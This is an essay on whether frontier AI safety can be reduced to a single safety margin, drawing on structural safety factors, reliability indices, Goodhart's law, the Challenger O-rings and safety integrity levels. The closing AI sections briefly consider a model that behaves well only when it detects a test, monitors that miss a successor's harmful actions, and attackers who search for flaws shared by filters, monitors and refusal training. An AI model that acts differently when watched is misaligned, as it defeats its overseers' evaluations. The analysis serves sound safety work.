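# Can AI Safety Be Reduced to a Single Safety Margin?

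## What a single safety number is and what it is meant to do

A scalar safety margin is one number that expresses how far a system is from an unacceptable state. Engineers and regulators have used such numbers for decades, including safety factors for bridges, maximum probabilities of catastrophic failure for aircraft systems, and capital ratios for banks. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and the governments that oversee them are now creating their own. Whether one number is enough depends on what people use it for.

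### Basic terms

Safety engineers start from the hazard, a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses what AI developers could learn from safety engineering. It distinguishes the hazard from the hazardous event, which is an event that can cause harm, and from risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

A river behind a levee illustrates these terms. The river is the hazard, and water pouring over the levee is the hazardous event. The risk depends on how likely a flood is in a given year and how much damage it would do. Town officials cannot observe that risk directly, so they read a gauge in the river. The water level is a proxy, a measurable quantity they use in place of the risk. If the officials plan to evacuate the town when the water reaches four metres, four metres is a threshold. If the levee is five metres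 high and the water is at three, the margin is two metres.

The water level is a scalar, meaning a single number. A vector is a list of numbers, such as the water level, the age of the levee and the rate of seepage beneath it. Two scalars are easy to rank, but two vectors often have no obvious ranking, since one town may have lower water and a leakier levee than its neighbour. To rank them, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, which combines several measurements into one, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, model A scores 2 for help with cyberattacks and 8 for help with biological weapons, while model B scores 5 on both. Averaging gives both models a 5, but taking the maximum gives A an 8 and B a 5.

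### Three families of safety numbers

A safety factor is capacity divided by expected load. A beam that fails at 30 tonnes and normally carries 10 has a safety factor of 3. The surplus capacity allows for weak material, unusual loads and errors in the calculation.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a class from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown valve, may fail. In the procedure Feakins and colleagues describe, engineers assess the risk, use it to set a target SIL, and then work out how much risk reduction they need and how to achieve it.

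Frontier safety frameworks are policies that AI developers publish on testing for severe risks and responding to them. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Many of these thresholds are still defined in words rather than numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in the creation of biological weapons, which identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

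### Three jobs for a number

People can use a number to measure a system, to trigger a duty, or to make a final judgment that the system is safe. A river gauge works well for measuring the river and triggering an evacuation. But it is a poor basis for declaring the levee sound, because levees also fail when water seeps underneath them, and a low reading doesn't rule that out.

A safety number can serve as a measurement, a trigger or a verdict, and each use has different requirements. A measurement should be accurate over the range that interests its users, and if it is somewhat off, the immediate result is a misleading chart. A trigger has to be available early, easy to obtain and hard to evade, and outsiders should be able to check it. False alarms are acceptable if a closer inspection follows. A verdict has to account for everything that could make the system unacceptable, because no further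 check comes after it.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, illustrates the difference well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. The EU's AI Act uses compute in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order, since revoked, required reporting for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

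Compute is much less suitable for deciding what safeguards a model needs. Some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless, and some trained with little are dangerous. Algorithms also improve every year, so the same compute produces more capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. They therefore want compute thresholds to be used to select models for scrutiny, and safeguards to be chosen after later tests. If a regulator does attach precautionary safeguards to the threshold, developers should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary. Later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it may never be given those tests.

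Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute should serve as an initial filter and capability as the key trigger for extra safety measures. A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, would in theory be the ideal basis for deciding on those measures. Other industries use risk thresholds. Under US aviation guidance, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But Koessler et al. consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds, so that risk figures "inform" decisions but do not "determine" them. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief, *Thresholds for Frontier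 AI Safety Frameworks*, takes largely the same view and describes capability thresholds as a compromise between what is easy to measure and what matters.

Risk estimates for AI have improved only a little since, and risk is still the hardest quantity to estimate, although it is the best suited to a verdict on safety. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate developers' thresholds into expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They built a working model for cyberattacks, but they describe its inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical limit.

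### The case for one number

Much of the appeal of a numerical limit is that a company can set it before building a model. Once the company has built an expensive model, it has strong incentives to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit fixed beforehand leaves less room for motivated judgment. It also ties the result of a risk estimate to an action, so that nobody can commission the estimate and then ignore it.

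A number also lets a company compare different risks. If analysts express cyber risk and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths, the company can put its safety effort where it prevents the most harm. Capability thresholds set without such a unit may allow far more risk in one area than in another. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates without adopting a limit.

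Comparison between companies matters for enforcement. Anterola and colleagues report that developers' thresholds differ in scope and precision and often rely on private tests, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed one. A company can then set a weaker threshold while claiming the same commitments as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to do the same. Common minimum limits that an auditor can check would reduce that pressure, though somebody would still need the power to punish a breach.

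A single number is also simple enough for legislators, journalists and the public to follow over time. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (2022), a study of indices that merge many statistics into one, lists among their advantages that readers can interpret one index more easily than a trend across many separate indicators.

The arguments from commitment and enforcement support several separate limits about as well as they support a scalar. A regulator could fix five limits in advance as firmly as one, publish them all, and require a system to pass every one. A scalar adds a complete ranking, in which any two systems, or the same system in two different years, have a definite order. It is also easier to explain and probably easier to negotiate. Whether those gains justify merging the measurements depends on how much information is lost.

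### The case against one number

Combining measurements into one number requires deciding how much of one harm offsets another, and readers who see only the total cannot see that decision. Models A and B above had the same average, so a reader who saw only the average would not learn that A is far more useful to someone building a biological weapon. Even a limit on a single kind of risk involves such choices. Koessler and colleagues name several: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They add that the ethical view behind a criterion can strongly affect which risks count as acceptable, yet those who set the criterion rarely state that view.

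A number also leaves out whatever its designers did not measure. Tests of a model's capabilities do not measure how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, or how well society has prepared. Two models with the same score may pose very different risks if one company restricts access and the other lets anyone download its model. More measurement can fill some of these gaps, but nobody can measure a hazard that no one has thought of yet.

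The last objection is that companies can game the limit. A limit on estimated risk makes it harder to argue afterwards that a high estimate is acceptable, but it gives the company a new reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own proposal. The company's self-interest now biases the measurement instead of the decision, and outsiders may find that bias harder to see.

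### The Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark in discussing how proxies fail. The Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy loses accuracy because people are rewarded or punished based on it.

When a ministry judges schools by their exam pass rate, the rate is a fair guide to the quality of teaching until funding depends on it. Schools then drill past papers, cut lessons in subjects without an exam, and discourage weak pupils from taking exams, which raises pass rates without improving the teaching.

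David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind the effect, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, and the school can illustrate each of them:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal match imperfectly, so the school with the best pass rate probably owes part of its result to luck.
- Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme values. Some exam practice helps pupils learn, but a year of nothing else does not.
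- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without one producing the other. A school that recruits pupils from richer families may raise its pass rate and leave its teaching as it was.
- Adversarial: somebody deliberately games the proxy, for instance a teacher who corrects the answers before the papers go off for marking.

The extremal kind is especially troublesome for safety work. *Embedded Agency* notes that it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, so observations in the ordinary range give little warning of it.

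El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the measure is *M* = *G* + *D*, where *G* is the true goal and *D* is the discrepancy, they prove that the outcome depends on the tail of *D*, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If these are common enough, the highest values of *M* come mostly from *D*, so selecting for a high *M* selects for error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but gave an example in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and over-optimisation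 does harm. A measure with small, bounded errors can thus remain useful even when it is optimised heavily, but the people who set a safety limit seldom know how large the rare errors are.

A developer also has much more reason to distort a score when its product launch depends on it than when it publishes the score out of scientific interest. So a number's success as a measurement is weak evidence that it will work as a trigger, and even weaker evidence that it can support a verdict.

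Some numbers are harder to game than others. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, had to consider gaming when they drafted a rule to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. If the rule counted all of a company's work, the company couldn't evade it by relabeling some of that work, but the rule would also restrict safety research. They chose a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much, and they say they are not aiming for a perfect metric.

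### The proposals of November 2026

These questions became pressing on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, asked laboratories to agree on evolving limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before each further step. Perplexity would measure progress and help determine when that proof is due, but the decision to allow the next step would depend on the evidence about safeguards. The post did not specify the first limit or who would check compliance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI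 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

In September, Anthropic, a rival developer, had instead proposed a vector of measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied directly to OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

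## Safety factors and the reliability index

Structural engineers have used numerical safety margins since the nineteenth century. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to a book on applied mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Engineers have since learned in some detail what such a number leaves out and have revised it more than once.

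### Capacity, load and variation

When a rope holds up a weight, the rope's strength is the capacity, *R*, and the weight is the load, *S*. The rope holds as long as *R* is greater than *S*, and engineers call the point where the two are equal the limit state. The safety factor is *R*/*S*, and the margin is *R* − *S*. Bridge designers mostly use factors, while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by a margin. One structure may need several factors, because resistance to permanent bending and resistance to fatigue are different capacities.

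In practice both quantities vary. Two ropes from the same factory differ in strength, and nobody knows next winter's snow load. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a 1961 paper, argued that the quotient of *R* and *S* therefore has a distribution of values, and that no single value has engineering significance except to indicate roughly where the distribution lies. The paper proposed the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety.

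The reliability index, which C. A. Cornell published in 1969, takes the variation into account:

β = (μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>) / √(σ<sub>R</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>²)

Here μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. The numerator is the average margin, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the margin if capacity and load vary independently. β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. If *R* and *S* also follow normal distributions, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

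Suppose the mean capacity is 200 and the mean load is 100, which gives a safety factor of 2. If both standard deviations are 20, β is 100/√800 = 3.54 and the failure probability is about 0.0002. If both are 40, β drops to 1.77 and the probability rises to about 0.04. The safety factor is 2 in both cases, but failure is nearly 200 times as likely in the second.

In *Structural Reliability Methods*, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) fix β at 4, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 30,000, and work out the required ratio of mean capacity to mean load. If nothing varies, a ratio of 1 is enough. If the standard deviations are 10 per cent of the means, the ratio must be 1.84, and at 15 per cent it must be 2.76. A code that required a factor of 2 everywhere would waste material on some structures and leave others too weak.

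β is easy to misread as a power of ten. The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) warn students against this mistake. A β of 5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million, not 1 in 100,000.

### How the same structure gets different factors

Another weakness of the safety factor is that, even when engineers know every quantity exactly, its value depends on whether they count a stabilizing force as extra capacity or as a reduction in load. For example, a wall might face an overturning force of 8 from the wind, while its anchors can resist 6 and its weight resists another 4, all in the same unit of turning force. Engineers can defensibly count the weight as capacity, which gives a factor of (6 + 4)/8 = 1.25, or subtract it from the load, which gives 6/(8 − 4) = 1.5.

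Ditlevsen and Madsen give a more extreme example, a reinforced concrete beam under both compression and bending. To calculate the bending, the engineer has to choose an axis, and the centre of the cross-section and the steel reinforcement are both natural places to put it. By moving the axis, the engineer can obtain any factor above 1 for the same safe beam. The factor is the same for every axis only when it is exactly 1, at which point the beam is about to fail. The calculation therefore shows whether the beam is on the safe side of the limit, but not how far it is from the limit, which is what a scalar safety margin is supposed to express.

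Cornell's index removes the ambiguity about the wall, because moving the weight from one side to the other leaves *R* − *S* unchanged. But the same failure condition can be written as *R* − *S* < 0, ln(*R*/*S*) < 0 or 1 − *S*/*R* < 0. *Invariance Problem* (Haukaas, 2024) calculates the index for each version, using a mean capacity of 30, a mean load of 20, standard deviations of 5 and 10, and a correlation of 0.5, and gets 1.15, 0.92 and 1.13. Converting the highest and lowest to normal probabilities gives failure probabilities of 12 and 18 per cent for the same structure. The results differ because the simple method replaces each function with a straight-line approximation at the mean values, and the three approximations place the limit state in different positions.

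Ove Ditlevsen pointed out this invariance problem in 1972, as did Niels Lind. It had done little harm until then because engineers mainly used the index to compare similar structures designed with the same formula. It became serious once they wanted to compare different kinds of structures.

Hasofer and Lind (1974) proposed a fix in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*. The engineer rescales the uncertain quantities so that they are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On a graph of the rescaled quantities, the origin represents the structure with every quantity at its mean, and the combinations at which the structure just fails form a line or surface. β is the shortest distance from the origin to that surface. Rewriting the equation does not move the surface, so it does not change β. With Haukaas's data, all three versions now give a β of 1.15.

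The repaired index measures the distance to the nearest failure but not how many other failures are equally close. Ditlevsen and Madsen illustrate this with a round safe region centred on the origin. If its radius is 3, β is 3 however many uncertain quantities there are, but the failure probability is 0.3 per cent with one quantity and about 44 per cent with nine. They regard this as an extreme case, because the failure surface of a realistic structure is usually almost flat near its closest point, and they also define a generalised index that accounts for the surface's shape. For a system with many unrelated ways to fail, however, the distance to the nearest one can make failure seem much less likely than it is.

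### Partial factors in building codes

Many building codes have replaced the single global factor with partial factors, one for each input. Engineers divide each strength by its factor, multiply each load by its factor, and check that the structure would still stand with these pessimistic values.

Suppose a code divides the strength of the wall's anchors by 1.2, multiplies the wind load by 1.3 and counts only 90 per cent of the weight. The factored values are then 5 for the anchors, 3.6 for the weight and 10.4 for the wind. The wall fails the check by 1.8, whether the engineer adds the weight to the capacity (8.6 against 10.4) or subtracts it from the load (5 against 6.8).

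Engineers discussed such factors in the mid-nineteenth century, but Denmark was the first country to develop a detailed code around them, beginning in the 1950s. The Danish code that Ditlevsen and Madsen describe starts from cautious values. For a variable load such as snow, it may use a level that the year's maximum has a 2 per cent chance of exceeding. The partial factors then allow for other uncertainties, such as errors in the engineer's model. The structure's own weight normally has a factor of 1, except where the weight keeps the structure from overturning, as with the wall.

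A code committee can choose the factors so that a range of typical structures has a β near a target value. Committees also rely on experience. Whenever code writers introduced a new format, they required it to produce roughly the same dimensions as the old one for typical structures. They reasoned that society accepts its existing buildings, so those buildings indicate an acceptable level of safety. Engineers have therefore kept a single number, β, for calibrating the code, but designers applying it work with several factors, each attached to a particular strength or load.

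### What a plain safety factor covers

Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment. The assessment helps them set priorities and judge the effect of a safety measure. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for it to yield an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

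Hansson's earlier essay identifies some of these dangers. In standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor compensates for five sources of failure:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- materials worse than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Probability distributions can describe variation in loads and materials. Imperfect theories, unknown mechanisms and human error are much harder to describe this way, because a calculation cannot easily account for the possibility that it is wrong.

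Even for loads and materials, engineers seldom have enough data to know how often extreme values occur. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a mean capacity of 200 and a mean load of 100, the engineer replaces the normal distributions with lognormal ones, which are skewed and exclude negative values, but keeps the same means and standard deviations. With standard deviations of 40, the failure probability hardly changes, from 0.039 to 0.042. With standard deviations of 20, it more than triples, from 0.0002 to 0.0007. The calculated probability for the safer structure depends much more on the choice of distribution, and the engineer may not have enough data to make that choice.

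Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, in which case leaving them out would be disastrous.

Reliability theorists reply that if a probability can express a degree of belief, an engineer can add a variable for model error and use judgment to decide how widely it varies. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, agrees that this approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but reports that in practice engineers still rely on other safety concepts as well, such as robust design.

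Plain factors have limits too. A factor of 2 covers an unknown error that reduces a beam's strength by a third, but not one that reduces it by two-thirds. Engineers have grounds to trust the customary values because structures built with them have mostly stood, but that record is much weaker evidence about a new technology than about the errors people make with familiar materials and methods. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) concludes that safety factor rules are methods for making decisions, not criteria of what is right. On that view, an engineer can reasonably use a factor of 2 without believing that it makes every structure safe.

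### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described how officials had used a safety factor to justify flying.

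Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that the rings had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman called this a strange use of the term. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The booster design did not allow for erosion, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

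The ratio was also a poor guide to the next flight. It compared a capacity measured by cutting a ring with a load caused by hot gas eroding one. The erosion varied between flights and joints for reasons nobody understood, so the next case could have been three times as deep. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to data, and some data points lay at twice the fitted value. Gas could also leak past a ring that had not eroded through, and the ratio did not cover that failure.

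Feynman found a more gradual loss of margin in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, NASA certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failure. The agency later applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at that same time, which removed the factor of 2. Officials defended the new limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. There was pressure to keep the limit high, because Challenger would have had an engine very close to it by the end of its flight. The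 episode resembles the Goodhart effect, except that officials changed the rule instead of gaming the measurement.

NASA's probability estimates were no more reliable. Management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

### Capacity and load for an AI system

To calculate a safety factor for an AI system, a developer has to decide what counts as capacity and load. For misuse, the capacity could be the effort needed to get past the safeguards, and the load could be the effort attackers make. If the safeguards withstand 200 hours of skilled work and the developer expects attackers to spend 100, the factor is 2.

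The developer could instead define capacity as the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, and load as the model's measured ability. This is closer to the safety buffers that some frontier safety frameworks place below a capability threshold. But the factor then depends on the test's scale. A danger level of 80 and a score of 40 give a factor of 2, but adding 100 points to both lowers the factor to about 1.3. Pretraining loss has a similar problem, since the loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer divides text.

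Hours of effort have a natural zero, so they avoid this difficulty. A bigger problem is that attackers search for the weakest safeguard, whereas the wind on a bridge is not aimed at its weakest bolt. In Ditlevsen and Madsen's example of a rope hanging from a hook, either part can break, so the capacity of the whole is the smaller of the two strengths. Likewise, an AI model's capacity is the minimum over every wording, language and sequence of requests that an attacker might try, and testers can cover only a small fraction of these.

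Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.0002 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Structural engineers design for repeated loads using a high yearly maximum, which they can estimate from records of wind and snow. Records of past attacks are a weaker guide, since attackers learn from their failures and copy methods that work. The load may even grow in response to better safeguards. Hansson mentions a mild form of this in ordinary engineering, where drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

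Capacity is also hard to measure when the hazard is the model's own behaviour. An engineer can test a steel beam and expect similar steel to behave much the same in a bridge, but a model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Retraining can also make earlier results obsolete, because a monitor that caught every harmful action by one model may miss those of its successor. A developer who relied on the old result would repeat part of the O-ring mistake by comparing a capacity measured in one setting with a load from another.

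Adding safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose a developer has three, and each fails in 1 attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1 attack out of a million. If a common flaw defeats all three in 1 attack out of 1,000, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times higher. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because each can still fail in 1 attack out of 100 overall. A filter, a monitor and a model's training to refuse harmful requests could share such a flaw if the developer built them all on the same base model. A disguised request that gets past one might then get past the others.

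Hansson's example of independent barriers is the planned Swedish repository for nuclear waste, which combines a copper canister, clay and deep rock. An unexpected defect in the copper would not weaken the rock. An AI developer could likewise combine a filter with measures of a different kind, such as identity checks on users and limits on what the model can access.

Developers also lack the experience that engineers use to set their factors. Code committees can look at generations of buildings that have stood under fairly well-known loads. AI has no comparable record, and its systems change quickly. If developers adopted a factor of 2 because bridge engineers use it, they would be copying the number without the evidence that supports it.

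Partial factors would be more useful. A developer could make separate allowances for attackers who work harder than the testers did, for tests that understated the model's abilities, and for changes between the tested version and the released one. Outsiders could then challenge each allowance separately. A model that failed the check with these allowances would need stronger safeguards or further tests. Passing would not be enough to show that the model is safe, because larger allowances for individual safeguards do not rule out a flaw that defeats them all.

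## Safety integrity levels and the limits of testing

A bridge is safe if its parts are strong enough, but a chemical plant or a metro also relies on safety functions that have to act at the right moment. Engineers usually state how reliable these functions must be as a safety integrity level (SIL). The main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote for electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains how the SIL procedure works and how engineers misuse it.

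### How IEC 61508 assigns a level

The procedure treats the plant and its ordinary controls as the source of danger, such as excess pressure that could burst a reactor vessel, and adds safety functions to reduce that danger.

1. Identify the hazard. Analysts look for ways in which the plant and its controls could cause harm, and find that the vessel could burst.
2. Estimate the risk without protection. They calculate that the vessel would burst about once in 10 years.
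3. Set the reduction. The company decides that it can tolerate one burst in 50,000 years, so the safety function must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000.
4. Assign the level. The shutdown function may fail on at most 1 demand in 5,000, a probability of 0.0002, which falls within SIL 3.
5. Meet the failure target. Engineers use the failure rates of the sensor, the electronics and the valve to show that the whole function achieves 0.0002.
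6. Meet the development requirements. The standard lists methods for specifying, designing, testing and reviewing the system, and they become more demanding as the level rises.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
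| 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

The on-demand column applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly column to functions that act often or continuously. The figures in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. The columns are easy to confuse, and Redmill cites the on-demand table in a worked example whose failure rate fits only the hourly one.

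A safety integrity level applies to one function in one setting. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, speed control has SIL 4 and door management has SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The risk-reduction arithmetic also assumes that the plant and its protection fail independently. If a power cut both raises the pressure and disables the shutdown valve, the valve does not reduce the risk.

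### Automotive levels

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 doesn't ask engineers to calculate a required risk reduction. They give each hazardous event three grades:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E1 (the driving situation is very rare) to E4 (it is common)
- controllability, from C1 (almost any driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (many could not)

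A table converts the grades into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. This is equivalent to adding the three digits. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum below 7 requires only ordinary quality management. If the steering could lock at motorway speed, for example, engineers might grade the event S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D.

This sum is an aggregation rule that involves trade-offs. Light injuries in a common situation (S1, E4, C3) get the same ASIL B as deaths in an uncommon one (S3, E2, C3). The grades have no common unit, so treating the two as equivalent is the committee's judgment.

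*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists approximate failure rates for the automotive levels: 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour for D, 10<sup>-7</sup> for both C and B, and 10<sup>-6</sup> for A. B and C share a rate, so they differ mainly in the work the standard requires. An older guideline for car software, published by the industry body MISRA in 1994, used controllability alone. It described failure rates in words such as "extremely improbable" instead of numbers, because its authors recognised that nobody could measure such low rates with confidence.

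### Random and systematic failures

A random failure occurs when a part, such as a valve, wears out or breaks. Engineers can estimate the rate of these failures by counting them among thousands of similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design, so every copy has the same flaw and fails under the same conditions. Because software does not wear out, all its failures are systematic.

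Software in use can have a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably, and so its failures do too. A program that fails on one input in a million and receives ten inputs a second will fail about every 28 hours. This rate depends on the program's surroundings as well as the program, so the same program may be much less reliable at another site. Some engineers conclude that a failure rate for software makes no sense, because a program is either correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept this only for the program taken alone.

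Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that if the rest of a risk assessment uses numbers, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that some practitioners they respect still reject figures for software as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that they can in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

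### Criticisms of SILs

Redmill's main concern is that people infer a result from having followed a process. He cites Hamilton and Rees, who warn against the tempting but false argument that a system is SIL 3 because it had to be SIL 3 and the team followed the SIL 3 process. Following the process gives some confidence, but the evidence seldom shows that software meets the target. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what the recommended practices prove. They found little hard evidence that the practices work.

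Redmill also describes several misuses and omissions:

- Suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although the pump's safety depends on where the buyer installs it.
- Engineers claim that two SIL 2 systems make a SIL 3. A British defence standard allowed combinations of this kind under strict conditions, including independence, but IEC 61508 did not.
- Analysts overlook the harm a safety function can do by acting at the wrong time. A fire system might release a smothering agent into a crowded room where there is no fire.
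- A SIL does not cover how quickly a system recovers. One air traffic control system lost power for a moment during a routine test and took about an hour to return to service. Meanwhile the controllers had only an old radio system.

SILs also raise a legal difficulty. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers can judge whether they have done so only once they have design options to compare, but they fix the SIL earlier, when they write the requirements.

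Defenders of safety integrity levels usually say that a level mainly sets how rigorous development must be. Redmill largely agrees. He says that since nobody can show that complex software meets the hourly targets, the targets serve to define the rigour of development. SIL 1 requires sound basic practice, including a quality system, repeatable and documented processes, and independent assessment, and higher levels add further requirements. This is a reasonable way to direct effort towards the most dangerous functions, but it means a buyer cannot infer from "SIL 3" how rarely the finished software will fail.

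### How much testing a failure rate requires

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* after a clean test, testers set this probability to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and they need about 47,000 trials.

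If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. For the aviation target for catastrophic failures, 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

SIL 4 on demand requires testing with 30,000 realistic demands, which a good simulator might supply. SIL 4 per hour requires 300 million hours of testing, or 34,000 years, and even SIL 1 per hour requires 34 years. Repairing the software after a failure may introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester restarts the count after each repair.

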